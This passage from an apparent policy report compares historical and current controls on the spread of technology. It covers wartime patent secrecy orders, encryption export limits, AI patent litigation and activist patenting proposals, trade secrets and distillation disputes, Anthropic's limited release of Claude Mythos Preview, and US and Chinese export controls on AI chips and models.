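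Longer secrecy reduced follow-on invention, at least for companies without government research contracts. Gross estimates that their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer, after adjusting for the general difference between the two years. In another estimate, the 1945 patents received 1.65 times as many citations, which implies that the longer secrecy cut citations by about 40%. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

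Most of the missing follow-on inventions would have come three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited patents that had long been secret about as often as the others, so secrecy seems to have delayed work on these inventions without making people forget them. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross could not observe the earliest follow-on patents.

The effect on inventors lasted longer. Relative to their pre-war records, firms whose wartime applications in a field were all under secrecy orders were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than firms with hardly any under such orders. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms and those without government contracts accounted for most of the gap. Gross thinks it unlikely that they kept inventing but stopped patenting, since large firms usually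 find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

Gross also looked for a commercial effect in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company. He searched five editions for 572 terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups showed no clear difference. This suggests the products reached customers a few years late, although other companies may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

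The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New terms from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when officials lifted the orders. But military secrecy rules also covered many of these technologies, and a study of published words would not detect spying. Gross therefore has better evidence that the inventions stayed hidden from the public than that they stayed hidden from foreign governments.

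### Export limits on encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. If a computer could try every 40-bit key in an hour, it would need 2¹⁶ hours, or about seven and a half years, to try every 56-bit key.

The American government wanted to be able to read foreign communications, so until late 1996 it treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, which companies needed permission to export. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that rules introduced then allowed exports of up to 56 bits if the company submitted a plan for products with key recovery, which would let an authorised party obtain the key. Companies could still sell stronger products in the United States.

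Foreign suppliers offered many alternatives to American encryption products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used methods stronger than the usual 56-bit standard, and the researchers judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. One of the strong methods, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key, had been public since the early 1990s.

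The survey shows that foreigners could buy strong encryption, but not how many did. It listed only about a fifth of the products as strong. Hoffman and colleagues also concentrated on finding new foreign products, so some of the growth may reflect a more thorough search. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group opposed to the controls, helped pay for the survey.

The controls probably had more effect on people who used whatever security came with their software than on banks or criminal organisations, which could look for a stronger product. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. A foreigner who never thought about encryption could therefore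 end up with a weak version. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, written by opponents of the controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

The best-documented cost is the business that American companies lost to Brokat, a German firm that offered German banks stronger encryption than the exported versions of American web browsers did. Within about four years Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by a committee advising the US government. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies were also losing sales of the software that went with it. The committee included industry representatives, and one firm's success does not show how much the whole industry lost.

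In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption after a technical review. It kept the power to review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern", as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains. The RSA patent expired in September 2000, which complicates any comparison of the periods before and after the rule change. Hoffman and colleagues left the economic effects of the controls to future research.

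### Delays and costs compared

| Control | Length of delay | Who was delayed | Cost to the controlling country |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bans | At most 7 years for the lace machine and about 20 for American cotton spinning, including delay from other causes | Foreign manufacturers, especially those without British workers or smugglers | Machinery orders lost to Belgium |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Up to 5 years of secrecy, and a few years for chemical products | The public everywhere, including American inventors | Less follow-on invention, and small firms leaving affected fields |
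| Encryption limits | Not measured | Mainly foreigners using ordinary American software | Sales lost to foreign firms, and perhaps weaker security in general-purpose programs |

Secrecy orders were probably the most effective of these controls because officials could act before an invention became public. British textile machines, by contrast, were already running in many mills, where thousands of workers knew how to use them, and foreign programmers could read published descriptions of strong encryption and write their own products. Secrecy orders also lasted only a few years and applied during a war, when most people accepted them. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office issued only about one secrecy order for every 5,000 applications.

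But secrecy orders also did the most direct harm to the country's own inventors. An export ban lets people at home use and improve the technology, but a secrecy order stops nearly all of them from learning that it exists. Gross's results for government contractors suggest that officials can avoid some of this harm by letting trusted firms share the invention.

Export bans were weakest against buyers who badly wanted the technology. A French manufacturer could pay a smuggler or hire a British mechanic, and a foreign bank could buy encryption software from Brokat. People with less money, fewer contacts or less interest in the technology were more likely to wait. A ban meant to delay a few determined opponents may therefore delay many harmless users even longer.

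The harm could also continue after the controls ended. Small American firms were still avoiding the affected fields in the late 1950s, more than ten years after the secrecy orders ended. British machine makers recovered faster. According to a petition that Gladstone read to Parliament, manufacturers in Zurich stopped making cotton machinery once Lancashire firms could get licences to compete with them.

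## Patents, secrecy and contracts in the AI industry

In September 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, warned that patents on basic machine-learning techniques could "hold up advances in AI". Its main example was Google's patent on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a neural network's units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Google could in principle forbid everyone else to use dropout until 2032. *Patenting Artificial Intelligence Might Hamper Progress, EFF Says* (Saez, 2018) quotes EFF's chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, who expected that in five to ten years patent trolls, firms that make money from licence fees and lawsuits rather than products, would be "popping up everywhere" with claims to techniques that researchers were then publishing openly.

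Eckersley's window runs from 2023 to 2028. He was roughly right about the lawsuits, which began to reach the leading AI companies in 2025, but there is little sign that patents have slowed AI.

### Patents and lawsuits since the warning

The patent lawyer Alexis Cohen counts more than 32,000 patent grants in the main machine-learning class in 2025, up from 426 in 2008 (*The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). That is growth of about 29% a year. Worldwide, AI patent grants have passed 100,000 for the first time (Esfandiari, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, 2026).

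Lawsuits are still rare by comparison. Owners asserted patents from the machine-learning class in only 53 American cases filed in 2025, and some of those were about detecting vaping or reading heart scans. The great majority of concluded cases ended in a settlement, a withdrawal or a ruling that the patent was invalid.

American courts have also turned against the kind of patent that EFF complained about most, which applies a standard technique to a new subject. EFF's example was a patent owned by the food company Hampton Creek on using machine learning to analyse proteins. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit ruled that applying generic machine learning in a new setting is not enough for a patent. Patent owners do better before the Patent Office's own appeal board, where they win most challenges at least in part. Cohen infers that the patents' main weakness is the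 rule against patenting abstract ideas, which the Supreme Court tightened in *Alice*, rather than a lack of novelty.

Most of the suits against leading developers are recent. In October 2025, one individual sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in a single case (GreyB, *Yonce v. Openai, LP*). In August 2026, a company called Many Worlds sued OpenAI over five patents (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, 2026). One covers turning stored documents and a user's question into lists of numbers, then finding the documents whose numbers point in the direction closest to the question's. In November, a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the step in which a model calculates which earlier words matter most for the next one (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). By early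 December, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had brought its third suit against a cloud company since May (Robert, *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?*, 2026).

Many Worlds' suit mostly concerns features built around a model, such as search and memory, which OpenAI could redesign or pay for. Attention is much harder to avoid because nearly all current language models use it. A court that upheld broad patents on it could seriously harm the AI industry. But researchers had published work on attention before 2017, and the defendants will certainly look for earlier publications that invalidate the patents.

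As with software, rapid growth doesn't prove that patents did no harm. Better evidence that they did little is that developers kept using the techniques that EFF worried about. Google distributes dropout in TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, under a licence that covers its patents. Harm to small companies would be harder to detect, because a start-up that stayed out of AI to avoid patents would not appear in any lawsuit. Cockburn and MacGarvie found that patents did discourage firms from entering software markets.

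Cohen expects many more suits, because smartphone litigation also took several years to build up after the first phones went on sale. When that litigation peaked in 2011, Apple and Google each spent more on patents than on research, according to a newspaper estimate cited in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020). Calvin and Leung describe this as spending on litigation, but the newspaper also counted patents that the companies had bought. Smartphones still spread quickly, so even a patent war over AI might cost developers billions without keeping many people from using it.

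Copyright has so far been a bigger legal problem for AI companies than patents. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors among the leading cases. Anthropic agreed to pay for past copying of books and continued to sell its models.

### Why the large developers rarely sue each other

Electronics makers collected software patents so that they could threaten countersuits, and the same threat discourages large AI developers from suing each other. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer who called this "mutually assured destruction". Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court in 2014 to make abstract software patents harder to get, but they kept accumulating patents.

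In October 2024, OpenAI published a pledge to "only use our patents defensively". The current version, OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), does not protect anyone who sues or threatens OpenAI, helps someone else to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". Patent lawyers at MBHB, in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), think these exceptions are so broad that OpenAI has promised little. A competitor that takes customers from OpenAI arguably harms it. Courts have little experience with such pledges. According to the legal study *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, the first court to analyse one was British, in a case between Moderna and Pfizer.

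Some lawyers told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI might be preparing for suits by patent trolls as well as competitors (*OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy*, 2024). OpenAI's patents would be of little use against a troll, which sells no products and so infringes nothing.

OpenAI also has few patents that could hold back rival research. *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the patent-analysis firm PatentVest, counts 69 families of related filings, 20 of which OpenAI acquired when it bought two start-ups. The other 49, none older than mid-2022, mostly cover product features, such as editing text inside a document or operating a computer through its screen. PatentVest slightly overstates the case when it says that none covers a model's architecture, its basic training recipe or the methods that make it behave. Its own table has a group of patents labelled "training/scaling/safety",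 and one patent covers a way to train a model on videos of people using computers. Anthropic owns about 17 families and filed only about one of them itself.

Both counts leave out recent work, since the Patent Office normally publishes applications about 18 months after filing. Even so, the two companies clearly do not depend on patents to protect their most valuable methods. OpenAI published some of these methods years ago, including training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and nobody can now patent what it published. It keeps newer methods secret.

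Calvin and Leung had expected litigation to lead to secrecy. In one of their scenarios, a large company starts suing for patent infringement, and its rivals stop publishing because their papers could be used as evidence against them. No patent war broke out among the developers, but they became secretive anyway because they had valuable methods that competitors wanted.

### Activist patenting

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want to use patents to slow its development. Contributors to online forums have proposed an "activist" patent troll, a charity that would acquire patents on important AI techniques and refuse to license them. American law makes this easier because an inventor can patent a method without having implemented it. The charity could patent a promising idea, wait for a laboratory to make it work, and then sue for infringement.

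Holding patents is fairly cheap. Calvin and Leung list 2020 fees that total $12,600 for a large organisation and $6,300 for a small one to keep one American patent in force for its full term. A small charity would therefore have paid $6.3 million over about twelve years to keep a thousand patents, plus the lawyers' fees for obtaining them. Suing a leading developer costs far more, and one forum contributor suggested that the charity would need hundreds of millions of dollars before laboratories took it seriously.

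The hardest practical problem is proving infringement. If a patent covers something customers can see, the owner can check whether a product uses it. Many Worlds, for example, based much of its complaint on settings that OpenAI documents publicly, including one that controls how randomly the model chooses words. A training method leaves much less evidence in the finished model. Once a case is under way, a court can make the developer hand over internal records, but the patent owner needs plausible grounds to reach that stage and has very few if the developer publishes nothing about its training.

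Developers could also vary the patented method. Westinghouse did this with Edison's lamp, though the company needed a new bulb and a factory to make it. A laboratory may only need to change some code and test the result. If the substitute works slightly worse, the laboratory might need more computing power to reach the same capability, and the patent would have raised its costs by the price of that extra computing.

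An American patent often takes two years or more to obtain, while AI methods change within months. This delay is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because the law lets an inventor keep an application pending and add new claims later, provided the original description supports them. Many Worlds traces its patents back to applications from as early as 2011, and it received two of them in May 2025, long after ChatGPT's popularity had made clear what the market wanted. An activist could do the same, but only for ideas they had described in enough detail years in advance.

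Because patents are national, the activist would need separate patents in the United States, China and everywhere else a laboratory might train a model. If the activist succeeded only in the United States, foreign developers would gain on American ones, and the most advanced laboratories might end up in countries where the activist had no influence.

For anyone worried about dangerous users, the most serious objection is that a patent publishes the method. Law-abiding companies would have to avoid it, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency could follow the published instructions. Laboratories seem unlikely to respond by patenting their own secrets, as forum contributors fear, because a countersuit is useless against a charity with no products. They would have more reason to publish their ideas so that nobody else could patent them, which would spread the ideas just as widely.

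### Injunctions and government use

To stop an AI developer, a patent owner needs a court order called an injunction, like those GE won against rival lamp makers. American courts used to grant injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won their cases, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The owner now has to show that it has suffered harm that money can't repair, that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side, and that it would not damage the public interest.

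Owners who make no products often fail this test. Four justices wrote in *eBay* that money may be enough compensation when a firm uses patents mainly to collect fees, or when the patent covers only a small part of a product. In such cases, a trial court would usually let the infringer continue and pay a royalty. If the royalty were 1% of sales, for example, a developer selling $10 billion of services a year would pay $100 million, which is unlikely to slow its research much.

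An activist could argue that its case is different because it has never wanted fees. The Supreme Court refused to rule out injunctions for owners who do not use their inventions, and cited a 1908 decision in favour of a company that had left its patent on a paper-bag machine unused. But the activist would still have to show harm to itself. A risk to all of humanity may not count, and the judge would have to weigh it against the interests of everyone who uses the product.

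Calvin and Leung explain that the American government may use any patented invention without permission, and that the owner can only claim reasonable payment afterwards. The same rule covers contractors working for the government with its consent. A national AI project, or a company building models for the armed forces, could therefore ignore the activist's refusal.

The government can also still impose secrecy orders, as it did in the Second World War. By Calvin and Leung's count, these orders covered 5,792 patent applications in 2018. An activist who applied to patent a dangerous technique might receive a secrecy order instead of a patent. The order would at least keep the description out of print, but the activist could not sue anyone while it was in force.

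### Licences with conditions

Other proposals would influence how people use AI rather than prevent them from using it. Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner published one in *Science* in 2023, and Schmit and Wagner explained it for general readers in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). The proposal builds on "copyleft" licences, which let anyone use and change a work if they apply the same terms to whatever they make from it. AI developers would release models and training data under such a licence, with ethical conditions added. Users might have to assess the risks of their product, label deepfakes or report biased results.

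Individual developers seldom have the time or money to pursue violators, so Schmit and Wagner propose that they hand their enforcement rights to a quasi-governmental body, which they call a "troll for good". The body could fine offenders, issue warnings and recall harmful models. As more developers joined, the shared stock of models and data would become more valuable, and a company that stayed outside would lose access to more of it.

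The plan depends on outsiders needing that shared stock. A company with its own data, staff and chips can train a model without it, and the companies with the most capable models are best able to do so. One forum commenter predicted that the enforcer would mostly hurt start-ups. Copyright may not protect a model's trained parameters, since a computer rather than a person produces them. If it doesn't, the licence would bind only people who had agreed to it. Someone planning a cyberattack with a downloaded model also has no reason to respect its licence.

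Calvin and Leung suggest a similar arrangement for patents, in which developers could pool their patents and license them only to companies that accept common standards, such as not building autonomous weapons. Competitors already share patents through pools, such as the one for DVD technology, but jointly refusing to license them might break antitrust law. An AI patent pool would also have limited influence over developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their main methods secret and seem to need few patents from others.

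Licence conditions can also speed up diffusion. In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues propose a licence for open-source code that would extend its copyleft terms to any AI model trained on that code, partly to encourage open-source AI. A developer that accepted the licence would have to share more of its model, which would work against efforts to slow proliferation. But developers might not need the licence, because an American judge ruled in 2025, in a case that writers brought against Anthropic, that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use.

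### Secrecy, employees and terms of service

The leading developers keep their best models' parameters on their own computers and sell access over the internet. A customer sends in a question and receives an answer without holding a copy of the model. Watt could not do this with his engine, because each mine had the whole machine on site, where any competent engineer could study it. The closest historical parallel is Celera's control of its gene database.

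Secrecy protects files better than ideas. Employees who move to a competitor take their knowledge with them, much as British craftsmen did, and California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a rival. A developer can make employees sign confidentiality agreements and can sue if they take documents, but it then has to say exactly what its secret was. Cohen cites a case that the analytics company Applied Predictive Technologies lost because it had not defined its secrets clearly enough.

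The best-known AI cases have involved copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017 over thousands of documents that an engineer had taken with him. Uber settled the next year by giving Waymo about $245 million of its shares. Baidu brought a similar suit against a start-up founded by one of its former executives. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. Ding had copied files for about a year before Google found out. Prosecution may deter other employees, but it can't retrieve information that has already reached a competitor.

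Contracts also restrict customers. Anthropic forbids them to use its services to train competing AI models, to reverse engineer the services, or to help anyone else do so. Even its agreement for schools includes these terms. OpenAI has a similar rule. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, points out that OpenAI can still enforce its contracts, copyrights and trade secrets despite the pledge.

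### Disputes over distillation

The ban on training competing models is aimed at distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them, without seeing the strong model's parameters. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models in breach of these terms. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, because most of the evidence is in the accusers' own records of who used their services.

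A developer has little legal recourse against a foreign company that distills its model. Trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering, and copyright is a weak basis for a claim because American law does not protect text without a human author. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but it would have to identify the company behind the accounts and then enforce a judgment abroad. Closing suspicious accounts is quicker, but the company can open new ones under other names.

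Distillation probably reduces a leading developer's advantage without eliminating it. The copier can't start until it has access to the new model, and by the time it has finished training, the leader may have a better one. The copier also needs considerable skill and computing power. It is hard to determine how much time distillation saves, because the companies accused of it also do a lot of original research. A developer that wants to prevent distillation altogether has to keep the model away from the public.

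### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Safeguards send some requests to a weaker model instead, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

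Anthropic's restriction took effect at once and needed no patent, regulator or court. Anthropic chose each user itself, so the restriction also discriminated between users far better than an export ban could. Britain's machinery laws, for example, delayed honest foreign manufacturers at least as much as smugglers' customers. Commey's model suggests that withholding an AI system can delay ordinary defenders more than skilled attackers, but Glasswing reduced this problem by giving some defenders access first. When one of them repaired a widely used program, everyone who installed the update was safer, even if they had never used Anthropic's AI.

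Anthropic could probably have kept the capability to itself for longer than two months. It ended the restriction voluntarily, once it thought its safeguards were good enough, and it also had a commercial reason to start selling. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough idea of how long the lead could have lasted. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have caught up around November 2026, so Anthropic used less than a third of its probable lead. A faster competitor or a thief could have shortened that lead, and publicly downloadable models would have taken several months longer to match Mythos Preview.

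Before the June launch, only chosen organisations had the model, so Anthropic could monitor a short list of users. Afterwards, its safeguards had to detect dangerous requests among those from the general public, and other developers could collect the new model's answers. Anthropic could still withdraw the model or tighten the safeguards, which Boulton and Watt could not do with an engine already installed at a mine. But it could not control when a competitor would release an equally capable model, or whether that model would have safeguards.

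## Export controls on AI chips and models

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview but couldn't stop other companies from training a similar model. Since 2022 the American government has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting the chips they train models on. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on both AI models and hardware.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

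The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the rule's aim as restricting China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military uses. The rule therefore covered chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips.

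BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits for chips, one on how fast they calculate and one on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Both speeds matter for training a large model, which takes thousands of chips working together. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Nvidia, the leading supplier, cut the data-exchange speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100, which it sold as the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

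BIS responded in October 2023 with new rules that took effect on 17 November, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. The rules dropped the data-exchange limit, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connection. That first workaround had lasted about thirteen months. Nvidia then made the H20, which calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

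The 2023 rules also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS restated this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), evidently because it thought some exporters had missed it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a much broader system in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). This system, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the rule would also have required a licence worldwide to export some unpublished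 model weights, the trained parameters of a model.

The control on weights applied only to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold would have become outdated quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

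BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Framework, which American companies and allied governments had protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule (Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025)). BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, only in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster). For those eighteen months, exporters had to guess which parts still applied.

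### Sales of H20 and H200 chips

Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20.

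BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse licences for such chips. They would now review applications case by case for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, but not for Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. Shipments of each product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The rule was evidently meant to preserve an American lead rather than to cut China off.

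Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its sales forecast for the next quarter included none, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

### The American rules in December 2026

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

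The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals anywhere in the world once a data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies computing power that scores more than 12 million on the scale BIS uses for chips, or about 760 H200s. A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its top speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects customers who want to train large models, but not small customers. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

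Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require the cloud providers it supplies to verify their users' identities and locations (Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*).

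Nobody yet knows how strictly officials will enforce the rule. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, had resisted it "to the bitter end".

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, part of a list of 40 that also covers medicine and solar power. The draft would restrict foreign deployment of models that contain controlled technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would not restrict foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which leave the model on the developer's computers.

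China would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). According to a Chinese magazine article (Rong Zhihui, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026), other models would need a licence if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world.

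Without the draft's exemption for technology that is already public, these tests would cover most of China's leading models. Rong explains that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters, but that their open versions would be exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is in the world's top ten, would also be exempt because anyone can download its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would need a licence because it is closed.

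It is less clear whether the exemption covers models that are still secret. The commerce ministry promised to simplify licensing for open-source exports, so officials might still be able to delay a model's first release. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The draft list may affect sales of companies more than downloads. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI-agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and Manus withdrew in August 2026. Rong thinks the case influenced the draft list, which covers transfers of technology through foreign takeovers. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, although China has not yet issued the final list.

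### Why chips are easier to restrict than ideas

A government can restrict chips because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. These companies depend on American technology, and the United States uses that dependence as a legal basis for controlling chips made abroad. Officials can also start with a short list of suppliers instead of watching every possible buyer.

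The number of chips needed also makes them easier to control. One copy of a paper or of a model's weights can serve a whole country, but a chip can do only one buyer's work at a time, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Chips are also hard to copy. French and Belgian workshops in the nineteenth century could copy a smuggled British spinning machine, but a Chinese company that takes apart a smuggled Nvidia chip still has no factory able to reproduce it.

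Chips also need replacing as better ones arrive, so if an export control stops working for a year, the buyer gains a stock of hardware but not a permanent supply. By contrast, nobody can withdraw a secret algorithm once it leaks.

Overseas rental weakens controls on chips, because a Chinese engineer can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. But the rental company and its data center are still easier to find than a file containing a model.

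### Estimates of chips in China

No public register shows how much computing power Chinese companies have. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure, which covers all routes and years. It says restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. That is about a million chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. SemiAnalysis sells data on this industry, and the summary does not explain how the firm calculated the total.

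A million chips is a lot for China to have when the controls were meant to keep it from getting any, but the number is little help in judging the controls unless we also know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. Alibaba alone announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

International comparisons suggest that China has a large shortage of computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15%. Their list covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their systems. American companies also spent far more on data centres, so the controls explain only part of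 the difference.

### What developers and suppliers report

Some Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of computing power to research.

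These statements are useful because they describe where the shortage hurts. But the people who made them have something to gain, since a chip shortage can excuse falling behind and makes any success look more impressive. DeepSeek's comment on V3.2 is the most convincing because the company admits a specific weakness in a technical report. However, it attributes that weakness to a lack of compute, which could also reflect the size of its budget.

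Economists have better data on the companies that sell to China. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when the government restricted exports to particular Chinese customers. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not cover. They lost a total of about $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study, which covers many technologies besides AI chips, shows that controls interrupt trade and harm the exporting country's companies. It does not measure how far they set Chinese AI back.

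Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025, mostly on H20 chips that it could no longer sell. The November 2026 rule may cost more. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The delayed business may come back, and other customers may take the chips, since demand exceeds supply.

### The performance gap

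Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

Estimates of how far Chinese AI developers lag don't measure the effect of the chip controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese developers might have caught up by 2025, or they might be three months behind anyway. People still often use these estimates to judge the controls. Critics see a three-month gap as failure, and supporters can reply that a gap remains after four years.

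The two figures also compare open models with closed ones, so they don't measure only the gap between China and the United States. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Export controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can buy, so something else must explain why its model trails a Chinese one. Developers may keep their best work closed, or put less effort into models they give away.

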